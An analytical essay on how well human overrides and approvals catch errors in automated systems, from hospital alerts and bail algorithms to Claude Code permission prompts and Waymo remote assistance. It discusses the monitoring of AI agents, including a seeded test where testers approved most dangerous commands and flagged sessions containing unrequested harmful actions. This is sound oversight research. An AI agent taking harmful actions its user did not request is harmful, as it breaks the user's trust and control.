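Investigators usually start with a crash, so they mostly see overrides that failed. The first Lion Air crew's success is famous only because the same aircraft crashed the next day. Suppose crews recover from one fault 990 times out of 1,000 and from another ten times out of 20, and crash the rest of the time. An archive of crash reports would contain ten failures for each fault, although crews recovered from the first 99% of the time and from the second only half the time. Investigators can learn from such an archive how an override failed, but not whether the system would be safer without a human.

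Accounts of rescues have the opposite bias, because a manufacturer has more reason to publicise a pilot its system saved than an unnecessary activation that startled someone. Patriot is an exception because the Defense Science Board counted successful engagements and sorties as well as the shootdowns.

Investigators also know the outcome when they judge the decisions that led to it. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who had been told an outcome judged it more predictable than people who had not. After the F-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in charge, saying he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley called this an obvious case of hindsight bias, since the crew had done what the Army trained them to do and probably did not know they had fired at an aircraft.

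Investigators can reduce this bias by giving test participants realistic time to recognise the problem. After an airliner lost both engines and landed on the Hudson River in 2009, some pilots in a simulator reached an airport by turning back at once. When the NTSB added 35 seconds for recognising the failure and deciding what to do, the attempt failed. The estimate that an attentive operator in Tempe had two to four seconds would be more convincing after a similar test with drivers who didn't know a pedestrian was about to appear.

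Petrov's decision is also easier to praise now that we know the alarm was false. He told interviewers that when he made it, he thought the chance of a real attack was about even. If the missiles had been real, an inquiry could have cited the satellite warning as evidence that he should have believed it.

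## Records of override in deployed systems

Accident reports omit most successful overrides, but routine logs include them. Hospital software records each warning that a doctor dismisses, and a coding tool can record each command that a user refuses. The easiest figure to calculate from these logs is the override rate, the share of a system's outputs that people reject.

On its own, this rate can't distinguish a good system from inattentive reviewers, so someone has to find out which overrides were right.

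### Drug alerts and warnings of deterioration

Hospitals can check whether overrides were appropriate by having experts re-examine past decisions. Nanji and colleagues (2018) studied three years of prescribing alerts at a 793-bed American teaching hospital. Staff overrode 73% of the alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate prescriptions. Across all the alert types they reviewed, about 60% of overrides were appropriate, ranging from 98% for duplicate prescriptions to 2% for alerts recommending a different drug because of the patient's poor kidney function. A hospital that ordered its doctors to override fewer alerts would therefore improve some decisions and make others worse.

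Wong and colleagues (2018) also looked at what happened to the patients. They reviewed 2,448 overridden alerts in intensive care and judged 82% of the overrides appropriate. Actual or potential harm from a drug followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. By those figures, fewer than a fifth of the overrides accounted for more than half of this harm. But a review of overrides leaves out the wrong alerts that doctors obeyed and the dangerous prescriptions that triggered no alert.

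Responses to software that warns of a patient's decline are harder to judge, because the patient's condition affects both the response and the outcome. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at five hospitals. The system flagged 6,877 patients with sepsis before they received antibiotics. Deaths were 3.3 percentage points less common among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

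Some patients may have died because clinicians responded slowly. But clinicians may also take longer over patients with several illnesses, who are harder to diagnose and more likely to die anyway. Statisticians call this confounding. Adams and colleagues adjusted for differences that the hospitals had recorded, but could not adjust for unrecorded ones.

Rossetti and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 74 hospital units to usual care or to a system that warns staff when patients are deteriorating, and followed more than 60,000 hospital stays. The risk of death was about 36% lower in the units with the system. This is strong evidence that staff using the system reduced deaths, but it doesn't show which warnings they were right to dismiss.

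### A faulty score at a child-abuse hotline

A software fault gave researchers another way to assess overrides. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving its child-abuse hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls, based on public records about the family. The staff decide whether to send an investigator. If the score for a child's risk of later being removed from home was 18 or higher, they needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

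For more than a year, some of the scores were wrong, partly because database queries returned zeros instead of data. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made. Their sample contained 11,802 calls on which staff had a real choice.

The staff caught many of the scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the calls whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the others. The results of the investigations support their judgement, as social workers opened a case for more than half of the families with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the other families in that range.

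The staff were less successful with scores that were too high. When the system wrongly labelled a call as requiring investigation, they investigated it 57% of the time, perhaps partly because rejecting the label required a supervisor's approval. They investigated 66% of all calls with this label, so they did distinguish between right and wrong labels to some extent.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still see the correct data in the original records and had done the job before the score existed. Someone hired later might not know how to assess a family without it. The standard of comparison is also imperfect, because an override counted as "right" if it agreed with the corrected score. That score is only a prediction, and a worker might have had good reason to investigate a family whatever the score.

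### Judges who depart from a risk score

At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, often with a risk score and a recommendation from an algorithm. If the judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether that person would have come to court, so half of the evidence needed to evaluate the judge's decisions is missing.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared judges' release decisions with an algorithm's at the same release rate in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of the 80 miss a court date or are arrested again. The algorithm would release the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If only 13 of those would have missed a court date or been arrested again, the judge's overrides made the decisions less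 accurate. Because both release the same number of people, the comparison doesn't depend on how many needless detentions are worth one prevented crime.

The study estimated the missing outcomes by using the court's almost random assignment of cases to judges. Strict and lenient judges therefore saw similar defendants, so the behavior of people released by lenient judges indicates how people detained by strict judges would have behaved if released. Even the most lenient judge detains some low-risk defendants, so the method has to extrapolate from the observed pattern. The results were similar across several forms of extrapolation and definitions of misconduct.

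Overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have done, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen at random.

The skilled judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, so a court could not have identified them from its override records. They also had about as much experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less skilled judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also became stricter with low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

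Results from one city may not apply to another. In a randomised trial elsewhere, giving judges a risk score did not make their cash bail decisions more accurate, but replacing the judges with the score would have made those decisions less accurate.

Override rates can also change with little change in accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and the defendants' misconduct rate hardly changed. A court monitoring only override rates might have concluded that the judges had started to trust the algorithm.

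A recommendation can also protect the judge who follows it. In Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A recommendation for leniency made lenient bail decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. Albright explains this by arguing that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For instance, a judge who releases someone against the recommendation may face more blame if that person later commits a crime than a judge who followed it.

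Some people override a system because they have a different aim, not because they disagree with its prediction. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied what happened after judges in Virginia began to receive risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. The scores changed who received longer sentences, but they detected no gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. The 2019 version of the study reported that judges were systematically lenient with young defendants, whom the scores rated as high-risk because young people reoffend more.

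Many judges consider youth a reason for a lighter sentence because young people are less culpable. Their overrides were errors by the algorithm's standard but correct under a common principle of sentencing. The bail study partly avoids this problem because the law there allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct.

| Study | Decisions | How researchers judged the overrides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
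| Nanji and colleagues | Three years of alerts at one hospital | Expert review of the reasons | About 60% appropriate |
| Wong and colleagues | 2,448 overridden alerts in intensive care | Expert review and later harm | 82% appropriate |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | 11,802 hotline calls | Comparison with corrected scores | Wrong scores overridden more often than right ones |
| Angelova and colleagues | Bail decisions in one city | Estimated misconduct at the same release rate | 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm |
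| Stevenson and Doleac | Felony sentences in Virginia | Imprisonment and reoffending after adoption | No detectable gain |

The hotline staff probably did better than most of the judges because their task was easier to check. Their score was wrong because its inputs were wrong, and they could easily look up the correct ones. The judges had to spot the mistakes of a forecast that was working as designed, with no record to check it against.

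### Reviews that last seconds

Reviewers who spend almost no time on each case can't catch many errors, so review times can reveal weak oversight even when nobody has checked the decisions. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, citing internal company documents, that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022. Software had flagged the claims because the diagnosis did not match the procedure under Cigna's rules, and the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that doctors could approve denials in batches of 50 without opening any patient's file.

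Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that the software only matches codes for common, low-cost procedures, does not use AI and speeds up payment to doctors. It also said that nobody is refused care because the review happens after treatment. That answers the charge that patients went untreated, but it doesn't address whether a doctor had reviewed the claim, and a patient whose claim fails may still have to pay the bill. Many of the denials may have been correct under the policy, but we can't tell how many from the 1.2-second figure.

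In April 2024, the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that the officers said marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing beyond a stamp of approval. According to the officers, the main check was whether the target was a man, and the army knew from an earlier sample that the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

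If the officers' account is accurate, the check could catch only one kind of error, a woman marked by mistake. More time at the screen would not have helped an officer spot a man wrongly marked because he shared a militant's name or used a militant's old phone.

The Israel Defense Forces denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. They described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently examine each target and confirm that it meets the conditions of international law and the army's own rules. The two accounts of what the analysts did can't both be right. Logs of how long each review took and what evidence the analyst opened could help show which is correct, but the army has not published any.

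### What users of AI agents approve

Developers of AI agents have such logs for their own products. The most detailed figures from 2026 come from Anthropic, which studied users of Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software. Anthropic chose what to measure and had a commercial interest in the results, because it used some of them to justify a change to the product.

By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for whole tasks. Plans are easier to judge than a long shell command, and they come up less often. But users may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so the higher rejection rate doesn't prove that people are better at spotting danger in plans.

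Many users had also arranged to see fewer requests. By June 2026, about half of the agent's command-line users had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The 97% therefore covers only requests that users had not already exempted.

Users also rely less on approval as they gain experience. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported Anthropic's finding that new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The share of work steps that users interrupted also rose, from about 5% to 9%. Anthropic interpreted this as users shifting from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

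The data can't establish that experience caused the change. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session, leaving a group who were more trusting from the start. A higher interruption rate also doesn't mean that users caught more errors, since they might interrupt to add an instruction they had forgotten.

Anthropic published less about how human involvement varies with risk. In a February 2026 analysis of agents that its customers had built, it estimated that people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Complexity is not the same as severity, but if complex tasks tend to be riskier, these agents are getting less human control where a rule matching control to severity would require more. Anthropic classified the actions with its own model and couldn't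 see everything its customers did to control their agents.

### Planting errors in real work

A 97% approval rate becomes informative once the tester knows that a particular request was dangerous. Airports have tested screeners with known threats for decades, using a method called threat image projection. While a screener works, software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags it, the software reveals that the threat was fake, and the screener can check the bag as usual. If the screener clears the bag, the software reports the miss. The airport can therefore measure each screener's detection rate over time without putting anyone at risk.

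Airports can also study what weakens detection. Meuter and Lacherez (2016) analysed such records and found that when bags arrived quickly, screeners detected fewer threats after about ten minutes at the screen. But a screener's score is reliable only after many trials. If a screener catches 80 of 100 planted images, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate runs from about 71% to 87%, which is too wide to distinguish most screeners from their colleagues.

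Tests with planted images can also overstate how well screeners detect real threats. The planted images make threats appear more often, which keeps screeners alert, and screeners may learn to recognise images that the software reuses. These tests also measure only whether a person notices something on a screen. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. That test covered the whole checkpoint, including body scanners and hand searches, so it doesn't contradict good results on planted images.

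Anthropic used the same idea to test human approval. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers, who worked with Claude Code in an artificial environment. The testers knew they were in a study, but not what it measured. In each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

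Anthropic also reported where the two disagreed, so it is possible to work out what a person would add to the automatic check.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A tester reviewing everything that auto mode let through would have caught six more dangerous commands out of 116 (about 5%). If the tester's errors had been independent of auto mode's, the tester would have caught about 16. The commands that auto mode missed were also harder for people to spot, so adding a person as a second check would have helped even less than expected from the person's poor detection rate.

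The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have read less carefully than a programmer who could lose a month's work. The automatic check also had an easier task in one respect, because Anthropic designed it to stop this kind of command. The comparison leaves out false overrides, because Anthropic did not report how often auto mode or the testers blocked harmless commands in the study.

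Data from real use show the same pattern but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety software had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

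Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team users in August 2026. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, in line with the usual principle that human control should increase with severity. But the seeded test gives little reason to expect permission prompts to be very effective, particularly late in a long session. A separate review of the planned change, by someone who has not just spent an hour approving prompts, would be a better use of the reviewer's time.

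### Remote help for driverless cars

When a driverless taxi can't decide what to do, it sends a question to a remote worker. Waymo, the largest American operator, described this arrangement in *Advice, not control* (2026). The workers don't watch the cars continuously, and the car can reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

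According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo told Congress that its remote assistance workers had never moved a car on an American road. They could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, but had done so only in training. Tesla told Senator Ed Markey that its remote staff can drive its cars at up to 10 mph.

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their remote workers intervene, and all seven refused to answer, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Without that number, nobody outside the companies can calculate an override rate, let alone find out how many of the workers' answers were right. The companies may have commercial reasons for secrecy, but the figures bear directly on whether a fleet can keep operating safely when few workers are available.

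They also told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describe a counterexample. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and asked a remote worker whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, and the car then drove past it. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt.

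The Waymo car had already acted correctly when a remote worker's answer reversed its decision. Markey's office suggested that a slow connection or a worker without an American driving licence might be to blame, and noted that half of Waymo's remote workers are overseas. But this worker was in Michigan, so an overseas connection was not the cause. A record of what the worker could see, and for how long, would be more useful than the worker's location.

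Even accurate workers can't help if too many cars need them at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a person. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a surge of requests created a backlog, leaving some cars waiting in traffic.

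After the December power outage in San Francisco, city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*). The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold (KTVU, *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*).

The staffing calculation for ordinary reviewers depends on cases arriving more or less independently. Here a single event made hundreds of cars send the same query within a short time, so a team large enough for any normal day was far too small. Waymo's main remedy is to give the cars information about power cuts so that they send queries less often. That shortens the queue but also removes a human check from the unusual conditions for which Waymo introduced it.

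Other failures never reach a remote worker. On 8 July 2026 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency services (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency said these were not rare edge cases and told developers to fix the problem at once.

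The letter gives no number of incidents and doesn't discuss remote assistance. Still, a system that relies on the car to request help has an obvious weakness here, because a fire scene the car doesn't detect won't trigger a request. Emergency workers at the scene may be the first to know that someone needs to intervene.

Since 1 July 2026, California has required operators to answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds and to direct their cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official request, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). These are among the few legal rules on human intervention that set a time limit. A 53-minute wait would break them, but even two minutes can be too long for an ambulance carrying a patient.

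From July 2028 operators must also have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they may need at once. They will send the state their records of blocked roads, immobilised cars and responses to emergencies, and the state will publish a quarterly summary for each company. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported in July that NHTSA is preparing federal guidance that covers remote assistance.

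The records that Legal 500 lists for California do not include how often remote workers answer queries from cars or how often their answers are wrong. A company could measure the error rate as airports do, by occasionally sending workers a recorded scene with a known answer, such as a stopped school bus with its lights flashing. The workers' answers to these tests would not move any car, and the regulator could ask for the results.
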